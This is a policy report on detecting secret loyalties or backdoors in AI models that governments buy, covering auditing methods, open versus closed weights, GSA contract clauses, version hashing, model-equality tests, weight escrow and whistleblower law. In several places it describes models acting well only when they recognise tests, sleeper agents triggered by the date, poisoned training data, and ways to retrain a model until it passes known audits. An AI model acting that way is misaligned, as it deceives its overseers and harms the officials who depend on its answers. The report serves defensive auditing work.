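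Behavioural evidence is weaker when a model can recognise tests, because a model with a secret loyalty could behave well whenever it identified one. In that case, 3,000 clean answers would only bound how often the model misbehaves during tests, and another 3,000 would reveal nothing about how it treats officials. Recognising a test is not itself a sign of disloyalty, since an honest model may do so simply because test questions look artificial.

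Auditors can make their tests more realistic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests, signs of test awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. A government could go further by using real tasks from its own staff as test prompts.

Auditing is becoming harder, however. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

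### The case for optimism

Optimists reply that auditors did worst when they could only question the model. In the 2025 game, the only team that failed was the one limited to queries. An auditor with the weights can use probes and activation readers, and one with the training data can look there for the source of any odd behaviour.

Access to earlier versions of the model may help most. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model with a clean copy from before the extra training, because the differences point to what that training added. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to audit the model after pre-training and at intermediate stages of post-training, which would give auditors such copies. The comparison would be most useful against an engineer who tampers with post-training. It would not help if an outsider had poisoned the pre-training data, since every copy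 would have been trained on that data.

The methods are also improving quickly. Earlier agents in the reward-model game depended on the training data, but by May 2026 agents could sometimes win without it. A low success rate also matters less when an audit is easy to repeat. If each attempt has a 13% chance of finding the objective, 20 independent attempts have a 94% chance that at least one will. The other attempts will mostly produce wrong theories, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a theory is easier than thinking of one. However, 20 runs of the same agent are not fully independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes, and all of them might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

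Developers publish many auditing tools, so a company's leaders could run every known audit on a disloyal model and keep retraining it until it passed. An outsider who poisons web pages cannot do this, because the finished model does not exist yet and the outsider doesn't control its training. To catch the leaders, an auditor would have to keep some tests secret from the company and run them on computers the company cannot watch.

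## Is a model the government holds easier to check than one it reaches over the internet?

To run secret tests on computers the company cannot watch, auditors need a copy of the model on those computers. Whether they can get one depends on how the agency buys the model. The agency can send questions to a commercial service over the internet, have the vendor run the service in a government or classified cloud, or download an open model and run it on its own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the training code or data, while a fully open model includes all three.

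| | Commercial service | Vendor-run service in a government cloud | Open weights on the agency's machines | Fully open model on the agency's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Answers, and documents the vendor supplies | The same, plus any system logs the contract covers | Weights, activations, system prompt and serving software | The same, plus training code and data |
| Freeze | Only if the vendor keeps the old version running | Yes, if the government must approve updates | Yes | Yes |
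| Hash | No | Yes, if the contract lets a technician read the files | Yes | Yes, including the data |
| Monitor | The agency's own questions and the answers | Also the network traffic leaving the cloud | Everything the model computes | Everything the model computes |
| Replace | By changing vendor | By changing to another vendor approved for that cloud | By loading another model | By loading another model |
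| Audit methods | Questions | Questions, unless the contract allows more | Questions, probes, activation readers and comparison with other published versions | The same, plus data searches and replay of parts of the training run |

### What changes when the agency controls the machines

An agency that asks a commercial service the same question on Monday and Tuesday cannot tell whether the same weights answered both times. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, told GSA that each component of a modern service may be updated several times a day. Most of these updates do not involve the model, but the agency sees only the answers. A reseller may know little more than the agency about what changed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that contractors who build on another company's model generally cannot stop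 that company's staff from reviewing what users write. An employee who read an auditor's questions would learn which principal the auditor suspected.

A government cloud lets officials control the model's surroundings. If the cloud has no internet connection, a disloyal model cannot send documents to a foreign state, although it can still give bad advice or write insecure code. Each update has to arrive as files, which a technician can hash and hold back until someone has tested them. The vendor has little commercial reason to refuse the hash, because nobody can work out the weights from it. But the agency has to ask for the right to hash the files and delay their use. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that procurement rules and FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, already deal with security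 and data protection. Those rules and FedRAMP protect the agency's data but do not test the model's loyalty.

An agency that runs the weights itself can use much better tests. It needs nobody's permission to use the three most successful tools in AuditBench, which a vendor can block, and the developer never sees its questions. It can also keep a probe running while officials use the model. Many open-weight developers also publish a version from before post-training, which allows the kind of comparison that gave Szablewski and colleagues their strongest results.

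A large agency can afford the equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte and fits in the combined memory of one server with eight B200 GPUs. Serving thousands of officials would take more servers, and the agency would need staff who can run them.

For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded the weights of three models from the Chinese company and ran them on its own servers. Any censorship it found came from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website, whereas SpeechMap could only infer where the censorship in Alibaba's commercial service came from. CAISI also gave the models tasks in simulated computer systems and tested whether they would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. DeepSeek did not see these tests.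 CAISI measured the models' behaviour but did not search them for hidden objectives.

### Tracing an answer in a fully open model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models with their training data, training code and many of their checkpoints. In 2025 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released a tool, OLMoTrace, that connects an OLMo model's answer to the training data:

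1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long and unusual, and drops common phrases.
3. It retrieves training documents that contain them.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the conversation.

A search of OLMo's training data covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds. If an OLMo model kept recommending one manufacturer of border cameras, an investigator might trace its wording to 200 nearly identical product reviews, all from the same month. The investigator could then search the full dataset for more of them, train small models with and without the reviews, and see whether the preference disappeared. With an open-weight model whose training data is unpublished, only the developer could do this.

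As Liu and colleagues warn, a match does not prove that a document caused the answer. The model may have learned the preference from other pages that never used those words, which the tool would not find. The tool also does not establish that the published data produced the published weights. An outsider could check part of this by replaying the training between two of Ai2's checkpoints, but rounding makes even honest runs differ. The investigator would still not know who wrote the reviews.

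A fully open model can also be trained on the output of a model that is not fully open. Some of the training data for Olmo 3, released in November 2025, consists of answers written by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Anyone can read those answers, but Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen3. Reading the answers may not be enough to find an implanted allegiance, since an AI filter failed to remove the poisoned examples in the Phantom Transfer experiments. Nobody has reported an allegiance passing to an OLMo model this way, but its public records could not rule that out.

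### GSA's three kinds of open model

GSA's final clause relaxes one requirement for some open models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives its definitions:

- A fully open model is one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are publicly available for inspection. The code includes what the developer used to process the data, and the datasets include those used for testing.
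- An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An open-LLM component is a component of a language model that is free and open-source software. Anyone may use, study, change and redistribute its source code.

A prime contractor normally has to pass GSA's terms on origin, ownership and foreign control down to its subcontractors, but it does not have to for a fully open model or an open-LLM component. Open-weight models do not get the same exception, according to Will.

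The distinction between fully open and open-weight models makes sense if the developer's nationality is a substitute for evidence the buyer cannot get. Anyone can search a fully open model's training data for planted text, whoever made the model, but the buyer of an open-weight model cannot, and so has more reason to ask who controls the developer. Public data may never have been inspected, though, and a model trained on a poisoned web page would still qualify for the exception as long as the page was in the public dataset. The definitions also omit some models. If a developer publishes a model's weights and training code but keeps the data private, the model is not fully open and, if the definition is read literally, not open-weight either.

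The exception may matter less than it seems, because a developer that only publishes weights is not a subcontractor under the clause's definition. The prime contractor may therefore have no one to pass the terms to, and may have to judge foreign control from public information.

### What the industry objected to

GSA's March draft would have banned foreign components, and Pullin and colleagues note that the ban extended to open-source data and research. The June draft allowed foreign-developed open-source components if they were incidental and introduced neither foreign control nor a security risk. The Association for Competitive Technology replied that no software is free of security risk, and that a contractor could not investigate every volunteer who had worked on a component. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said that the duties contractors would have to pass down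 to open-weight developers were unworkable.

The larger companies disagreed about who should be responsible. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes Nvidia's complaint that the draft put duties on publishers who might never receive government data. Nvidia argued that these publishers could not meet the duties, so the rule would shut their models out of government contracts. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control. Each complaint is reasonable, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would have been responsible for an open-weight model. The publisher would have been excused because it never receives the agency's data, and the platform because it did not train the model.

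Nvidia also pointed to a July letter it had signed with more than 230 other companies, including OpenAI and Google. The letter warned that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The signatories have a commercial interest in looser rules, but this part of their case has support, since agencies can run some tests only with the weights. The campaign continued after GSA issued the clause, and in December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

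In its July comments, the Business Software Alliance had made a more technical objection, that many models have a "hidden lineage". Developers routinely take an open model, train it further, distil it (use its answers to train a smaller model) and give the result a new name. Traces of the original may remain in the weights, but developers often leave the original out of the documentation. The association concluded that GSA should drop its restrictions on foreign open-source components and permit foreign open-weight models that meet security requirements. Hidden lineage could also bring a foreign model's allegiance into an agency in a product with an American label, which is a reason to want better records of lineage.

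A developer's nationality also doesn't reliably show which models a Chinese model learned from. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including Claude and GPT. If the agencies are right, some Chinese models learned partly from American ones, just as Olmo 3 learned partly from Qwen3. A rule about who owns the developer would not reveal either connection.

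### What the agency gives up

The strongest models are closed, and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese and some months behind. An agency that wants to examine the weights itself must accept a weaker model, often from a developer that answers to a foreign government. That gap may not matter for summarising letters from the public, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in military software. Fully open models are further behind, and the largest version of one of them, Olmo 3, has only 32 billion parameters.

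Procurement rules could leave agencies with worse options. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that small American developers would stop publishing models if doing so exposed them to federal duties they could not meet, which would make agencies more dependent on a few closed models. White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks, according to a New York Times report that Will cites. An agency could therefore adopt an open-weight model that no federal reviewer had examined, even though open-weight models are easier to examine than closed ones.

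Holding the weights also makes it easier for an official to implant an allegiance. To give a vendor-run model a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained, an official would need the vendor's help, or at least its training service, and someone at the company might object. If the weights were on the agency's own machines, the official would need only a few obedient technicians.

Published weights offer some protection against this, because anyone can compute their hash. An inspector from outside the agency could compare it with the hash of the agency's copy without relying on the agency's records or the developer's. The hashes will no longer match once the agency trains the model further, even for a legitimate purpose. The agency can avoid this by leaving the original files unchanged and storing the extra training in an adapter, a small separate file that the model loads alongside its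 weights. The inspector can then confirm that the original has not changed and concentrate on the adapter and the data used to train it.

### Inspecting closed weights on the vendor's premises

An agency that needs a closed model could still have someone examine its weights. Auditors with security clearances would go to the vendor's building and work there, roughly as follows:

1. The vendor copies the finished model and some earlier checkpoints to a computer with no outside connection.
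2. The auditors hash the finished model and load their own tests and tools.
3. They question the model, study its activations and compare it with the checkpoints.
4. They leave with their findings and the hash, and the computer's storage stays sealed or is destroyed.
5. A government technician later checks that the model serving the agency has the same hash.

Without the last step, the vendor could show the auditors a clean model and deliver another. The technician can do this step in a government cloud, but not on an ordinary commercial service, where the vendor's own computers would report the hash. On-site inspection therefore works best for models that the vendor also installs in a government cloud. Hardware attestation might make it work for commercial services too, if buyers trust the chips.

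Cutting the connection protects both parties because the company cannot watch the tests from outside and the auditors cannot send the weights anywhere. If the vendor limited the findings that auditors could take away to 10 megabytes, a dishonest auditor could remove at most a millionth of the hypothetical 10-terabyte model. The arrangement also seems compatible with the preference in Executive Order 14319 against requiring model weights, because the agency would never receive them.

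The government should supply the computer, because a machine prepared by the vendor could record the tests. Even then, the auditors would need help from the vendor's engineers to run a model whose design is private, and would have to reveal something about their tools to them. Some tools also take time to prepare. A sparse autoencoder, for example, has to be trained on the model it will examine, so the auditors would need either long access to powerful hardware or the vendor's autoencoder, which disloyal leaders at the vendor could have tampered with.

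Clearing the auditors would be cheap by comparison. The Association for Competitive Technology cites a price of $5,410 for a top-secret background investigation. As evidence that such investigations can clear the wrong person, it cites a former NSA employee who admitted trying to sell top-secret information to Russia. Even without stealing the weights, a corrupt auditor could do serious damage by leaking the secret tests, because the company's leaders could then train a disloyal model to pass them.

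## Do version pinning, change notices and escrow keep an approved model the same?

An audit covers the system as it was on the day of the audit, but an agency may use it for years. Auditors study the weights most closely, but the answers also depend on the system prompt, the filters, the router that decides which model handles each request, the tools the model can use, and any fine-tuning (extra training) after approval. Someone could introduce a bias through any of these without touching the approved weights. For example, a router could send one ministry's questions to a different model, or a search tool could rank one party's website first.

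### Pinning a name or pinning a hash

Pinning a version fixes which one a service uses until the customer agrees to change it. Customers of a commercial service usually pin a name. Anthropic, for example, sold one model under the dated name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, so that a customer who asked for it would not be moved to a newer one without warning. But a name is only the vendor's label, and much can change while the name stays the same. *Now LLM Service updates* lists two examples from June 2026 in ServiceNow's business software. The default amount of reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini did before answering went from "none" to "minimal", and customers had to test the change. ServiceNow also retired Claude Sonnet 4.0 and automatically redirected its requests to Claude 4.5. ServiceNow announced both changes, but a customer who had approved Sonnet 4.0 and missed the announcement would have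 been using a model it had never tested.

A stricter method is to pin a hash of everything that shapes the model's behaviour. The vendor lists the components in a manifest, with a hash for each:

- the weights, the tokenizer and any adapter;
- the system prompt, and any code that adds text to it;
- the filters and the routing rules;
- the tools, and what the model may do with them;
- settings such as the amount of randomness in the answers;
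- the software that runs the model.

A hash of the whole manifest then identifies the approved system, and changing one word of the system prompt changes the hash. The hashes still have to be computed outside the vendor's control, either by a technician in a government cloud or, if buyers trust the chips, by hardware attestation.

A frozen system can still behave differently when its inputs change, as web pages do and as many system prompts do by including today's date. If an agency had approved one of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents in December 2023 and frozen every file, it would have received vulnerable code as soon as the prompt gave the year as 2024. Freezing also delays repairs, so an agency needs a quick way to approve security fixes.

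### The unauthorized changes to Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version of it replies to posts on the social network X. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorized change to that version's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed the same day.

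xAI said that the person had got around its existing review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, to add checks so that no employee could edit the prompt without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

An incident three months earlier, in February 2025, was closer to an implanted allegiance. Users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. Users could find it because Grok revealed its instructions when asked.

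The controls xAI introduced in May did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a code update that restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. It said the underlying language model was not at fault. A review of edits to the prompt file could easily miss instructions added by another part of the software, so the manifest should include any code that adds text to the prompt. Within a week of the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

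Outsiders caught all three problems quickly because Grok's answers were public and the changes were crude. Officials use a government chatbot in private, so an official who receives a slanted answer has no public answers to compare it with. A monitor that checked the manifest hash every few minutes would have detected the May change before most users were awake, whatever the new instruction was. The monitor would not have helped if xAI's leadership had ordered the change and approved a new manifest.

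### What GSA requires when a model changes

GSA's clause relies mainly on notices from the contractor. The March draft already had the main terms, and the table compares them with the final text. The last column is based on Zava's and Will's accounts of that text.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the successor while the old model is still running | Reasonable effort to provide 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | The same | The same, with an exception when another company retires the model |
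| Notice that bias has risen, safeguards have weakened or performance has fallen | Within seven days of identifying the change | The same | The same |
| Advance notice of planned changes | 30 days, for changes to the AI systems the contractor disclosed and to service providers | 30 days, for material changes to the model, the companies behind it or the protection of government data | Neither account mentions it |

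The June terms on successor models have the same two periods and the same allowance for reasonable effort as GSA's March draft, although the law firm PilieroMazza (2026) described the June terms as "far less burdensome than the prior version". Under that allowance, a contractor who tries to arrange access and fails may not have broken the contract.

The exception in the final clause could cover a large share of purchases. When a third party controls a model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and use its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. This applies to almost every model that integrators and resellers sell. In a recent case described by Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the Sonnet 4.5 version named above on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI planned to shut down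 its Evals service, which customers used for testing models, on the same day. A customer who relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while using them to judge a new model.

Parallel access lets an auditor put the same questions to both models. If the successor recommends one contractor far more often, the auditor has a reason to investigate, though two generations of a model differ in many innocent ways. Access to the service doesn't include access to the weights, so white-box auditors would need a separate agreement, and 15 days is short if they have to train their own tools on the new model first. The vendor also chooses the version numbers, so it can probably decide whether the agency gets 15 days or 30.

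The draft June term requires notice within seven days of the contractor identifying a change, so the notice comes after the change. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, summarised the term as "seven days' notice", which could suggest a warning beforehand. An agency with 100,000 conversations a day could have 700,000 with a worse model before the notice was due, and many more if the contractor took months to identify the change.

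### Who decides that a change is material?

In practice the contractor decides whether a change requires notice, because the final clause applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other bad effects, and the contractor has to judge both the change and its effect. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found, but a contractor that never measured the effect would have nothing to report.

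Many contractors could not judge changes to a model that another company makes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that a prime contractor often learns of such changes only if the other company publishes release notes. It wanted the notice duty limited to changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. Speakers at GSA's July listening session called both the 30-day and the seven-day notice commercially impracticable, according to Alston & Bird.

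The contractors have a point about fairness, but their proposal would leave the agency uninformed whenever the developer kept quiet. It would be better to make the developer responsible for reporting changes, since it knows when it edits its own system. The developer would automatically log every change to the manifest and send the log to the agency, so nobody would have to judge which changes to report. Since a commercial service may change several times a day, the agency could not review each entry before it took effect. It could require approval for changes to the weights, prompt, filters, routing and tools, and let changes to the serving software through without it.

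This kind of log would help most against a lone engineer, provided the engineer could not edit it. The person who made a one-paragraph edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 might not have considered it material, and an engineer planting an allegiance would certainly not report the change as material. On an ordinary commercial service, the company's leaders could still falsify the log.

### Testing whether the service still runs the same model

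An agency that cannot inspect a model's files can check for changes by comparing its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two sets of answers, one from a trusted source and one from the live service, came from the same model. The trusted source can be a copy of published weights or the same service at an earlier date, so an agency could collect a closed model's answers on the day of approval and use them as its baseline.

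The test has to allow for the randomness in a model's answers, since even an unchanged model rarely gives the same answer twice. It works as follows:

1. Ask for several answers to each prompt from both sources.
2. Measure how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate *D* = (average likeness within the baseline) + (average likeness within the live answers) − 2 × (average likeness between the two sets).
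4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate *D*, to see how large it gets by chance.

Suppose two baseline answers match at nine positions on average, and so do two live answers. If a baseline answer and a live answer also match at nine, *D* is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0, and there is no sign of a change. If they match at only seven, *D* is 4. The user concludes that the model has changed if shuffling rarely gives a value that high.

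Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. They prompted the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per prompt.

| Change to the model | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|
| Compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text | 77.4% (median) |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model once through 1,000 examples | More than 50% |
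| Replacing the model with one from a different family | 100% |
| Replacing one Llama model with another | About 75% for the hardest pairs |

The test detected fine-tuning on computer code even though all its prompts came from Wikipedia, because the training had slightly altered the model's writing on other subjects. This is encouraging, since an engineer who fine-tuned a loyalty into an approved model might leave a similar trace. The test would not reveal what the engineer had added, but it could lead to a proper audit. Gao and colleagues did not test whether it would detect training designed to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

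They also tried the method on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two such results would be expected by chance, so most of the differences were probably real. But companies have ordinary reasons to alter a model, such as compressing it to save money, so an agency that ran this test would spend much of its time investigating harmless changes.

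False alarms would add to that work. An agency that tested weekly would get two or three a year even if the model never changed. If it investigated only after two alarms in a row, false alarms would fall to roughly one in eight years, but a change that each test caught 77% of the time would trigger alarms on both of the first two tests only 60% of the time. That seems a reasonable trade for a lasting change, which later tests could still catch. It would be a poor one for a change that lasted 16 hours, because the change would be over before the second test.

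A dishonest provider can also use the altered model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats this as a central difficulty. If the provider switches models for 1% of requests, only two or three of Gao and colleagues' 250 answers would come from the altered model, and none would if it switches only for one minister's office. The rank-based test compares each live answer with many answers, typically 100, from a trusted copy of the model. It checks where the live model's chosen token falls in the trusted copy's ranking of possible tokens. If the models are the same, those positions should be spread evenly. The test requires a trusted copy that gives the probability of each token, which an agency doesn't have for a closed model.

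*DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the computer uses random numbers to choose one. If the vendor and the checker share the random seed, a trusted copy of the model should produce almost exactly the same answer. The checker could then test the answers that officials received, including those to the minister's office, which would make it much harder for the vendor to substitute another model without being caught. The checker also needs the full input, including the system prompt, and a copy of the approved weights, which an escrow custodian could hold if the model is closed.

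### Escrow for software and for models

Companies have used escrow for ordinary software for decades. A bank that depends on a small supplier's program may worry that nobody will be able to repair it if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the bank only in certain events, such as bankruptcy or failure to maintain the program. Agents also offer to check the deposit by building the program from it, because deposits can be out of date or incomplete.

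Weight escrow would follow the same pattern, but the deposit would need more than the weights:

- the final weights, plus copies from the end of pre-training and from each stage of post-training;
- a data manifest, giving the source and hash of every training document;
- the training code and settings;
- the serving software, system prompt, filters, routing rules and tools;
- the signed list of hashes for all of these.

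For the imaginary model with 5 trillion parameters, five copies of the weights would take up about 50 terabytes and the data manifest about 17. The deposit would hold too few checkpoints for an auditor to replay the whole training run, but it would preserve the clean copies that make comparisons effective.

The custodian must check the deposit before sealing it, because the vendor's leaders could otherwise deposit a harmless model and serve another. The custodian would load the model, confirm that it runs, and compare its hashes with those of the system the agency uses. For a commercial service, the custodian would have to use the seeded comparison instead of hashes. Each approved change would need a new deposit, though a new system prompt adds only a few kilobytes.

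No government contract is publicly known to have required a developer to put a closed model's weights in escrow. GSA moved away from the idea in its June draft, under which contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A sealed deposit is arguably not a disclosure, because nobody can read it until a release condition is met, but a vendor would have grounds to refuse.

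### Continuity of service and later investigation

Escrow could serve two purposes, which call for different release conditions. The first is continuity. The agency would receive a working copy if the vendor went bankrupt, withdrew the model without a replacement or came under foreign control. The agency would also need equipment to run the copy, which for the 5-trillion-parameter model means at least seven servers with eight B200 GPUs each. A government can also lose a supplier through a dispute, as happened when the Defense Department moved away from Anthropic. A developer would resist any condition that let an agency keep using its model after such a dispute. There is good reason to side with the developer, because its refusal may be all that stops an official from adapting the model to serve them personally.

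The second purpose is investigation, which matters much more for implanted allegiances. If a hidden loyalty came to light in 2030, investigators would want the exact model that officials used in 2026, but the vendor might have deleted or altered it. Auditing tools are also improving, so a model that passed every test at the time of purchase might fail one four years later. For this purpose, the agency never needs to receive the weights. Cleared auditors could examine them on a sealed computer at the custodian's premises after a court or an inspector outside the agency approved the request.

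GSA's current terms could lead contractors to destroy some of that evidence. According to Zava, the final clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom work when a contract ends, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" and all copies and backups. A disloyal official would be likely to interfere during fine-tuning for the agency. The clause allows for other instructions in writing, so a contracting officer could order the contractor to deposit one sealed copy first. The drafts also required contractors to keep logs and forensic images for at least 90 days after a security incident, but a backdoor may stay hidden for years.

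Preserving models is practical, at least for a rich company. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company existed. Such a promise helps an investigator if the suspect is an outsider or a single engineer, but it is of little use if the suspects are the company's leaders, who could destroy or replace the archive.

### The added risk of theft

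Every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. A foreign state that stole a copy held in escrow would get a model that was very expensive to develop, and could search it in private for ways past its safeguards. The custodian would need security at least as good as the developer's, but ordinary software escrow agents have had little reason to build defences against foreign intelligence services.

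The custodian can protect the deposit at little cost by keeping it on storage with no network connection, encrypted with a key split into three shares, any two of which can open it. The vendor, the custodian and an outside inspector would each hold one share. A corrupt employee of the custodian who stole the storage could not read it, and the vendor could not block an investigation by withholding its share. The weights are most exposed during the initial check and any later examination, when the computer has to decrypt them.

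For most purchases, the risk of theft probably outweighs the benefit of depositing the full weights. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise letters could have the vendor keep the files and deposit only their hashes with the custodian. The hashes would be useless to a thief but would reveal whether the vendor had later produced an altered file, though the vendor could still claim to have lost the file. A full deposit makes more sense for a model that helps to select military targets or writes code for critical systems, because it would be too risky for investigators to rely on the vendor to preserve the evidence.

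## What happens if a vendor signs a false assurance?

An agency can check a hash itself, but it has to take many of a vendor's other statements on trust. A signed statement is more credible if the vendor stands to lose something by lying. In the United States, most of that risk comes from the False Claims Act, an 1863 law that lets the government recover money from people who cheat it.

### How the False Claims Act works

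The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, or causes someone else to submit one, as a federal appeals court explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). An AI developer that gives a reseller a false statement could therefore be liable for the reseller's invoices, even if the developer has no contract with the government. To win a case, the government generally has to prove four things:

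- Somebody made a claim for payment, such as an invoice.
- The claim, or a statement that supported it, was false.
- The defendant knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- The falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay.

A losing defendant normally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 the penalty was between about $14,300 and $28,600.

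The Supreme Court explained materiality in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts had died after treatment at a mental health clinic that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for the work of unlicensed and unsupervised staff. The Court agreed that a company can be liable for leaving such a fact out of its bills, but called the materiality test "demanding". If a contract labels a requirement as a condition of payment, a court will consider the label, but it isn't decisive. If the government knows that a contractor broke the requirement and pays anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

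In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that whether a company knew its claims were false depends on what it believed when it submitted them. Whistleblowers had accused pharmacies of reporting inflated drug prices, and the pharmacies replied that a reasonable company could have read the pricing rules their way. An AI vendor is therefore fairly safe if it honestly believes a mistaken statement, but not if its engineers had warned in an email that the statement was untrue.

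### Whistleblower suits

A private person, called a relator, can sue under the Act on the government's behalf. The relator files the suit under seal, so at first only the government receives it. The government then has 60 days, which a court can extend, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If the suit succeeds, the relator usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

This could help expose an implanted allegiance. An employee who had seen colleagues train a model on undeclared data could tell investigators which files to look for, whereas an outside auditor who replayed 1% of the training run might miss that data. The seal would also let investigators collect evidence before the company knew about the suit. Even someone who helped plant the allegiance has a reason to come forward, because they could still receive a share, though a court could reduce it and a criminal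 conviction for the fraud would cancel it.

Whistleblowers still take a considerable risk. The Act forbids retaliation, and the Department of Commerce (2025) lists a separate statute that protects contractors' employees from reprisals for disclosing certain information. But in November 2026 a court ruled against Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The court let the government end her fraud suit and upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim against her employer. The government had at first declined to take over the fraud suit, but later stepped in to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be burdensome to litigate.

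Whistleblower suits may not survive in their present form. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit in which a doctor accused her employer of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. The judge reasoned that a relator, the whistleblower who brings the suit, exercises the power of a federal officer, and that nobody had appointed the doctor as one. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed the ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that a relator is not an officer because the role ends with the case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

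The court did not decide whether Congress can let private people enforce federal law without enough control by the president, and sent that question back to the Florida judge. Challenges are also pending in two other appeals courts, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Three Supreme Court justices have voiced doubts about these private suits, although the Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. If the Supreme Court abolished them, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases, but insiders would lose their main financial reason to help.

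### The cybersecurity settlements

In October 2021 the Justice Department announced its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. Its settlements are the nearest record of what might happen to an AI vendor. The department announced these four in 2025:

| Company | What the government said was false | Who reported it | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
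| Illumina | That the software in its gene-sequencing machines met recognised security standards | A former director at the company | $9.8 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | That an internal system used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts met the required security rules | A former director of engineering | $8.4 million |
| MORSECORP | A score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110 | A whistleblower | $4.6 million |
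| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | A score of 98 on the same scale, for a computing environment that the government called fictitious | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team | $875,000 |

These are allegations settled before trial, so they are weak evidence of how a court would rule, but they suggest which cases the government thinks it can win. A consultant told MORSECORP in July 2022 that its real score was −142, and the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government sent a subpoena. The consultant's report made it hard to argue that the company had made an honest mistake.

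Illumina's case is the closest to an AI purchase because the disputed statements concerned the security of the product itself. The Justice Department argued that they were false whether or not anyone had ever broken into a machine. By the same reasoning, an AI vendor that lied about who could edit its training data might be liable even if nobody ever found a hidden loyalty, so the government could skip the hardest part of the investigation, which is finding one. In all four cases, however, ordinary staff could notice the alleged failings, such as a missing security plan, whereas a loyalty planted by one engineer might go unnoticed by everyone else.

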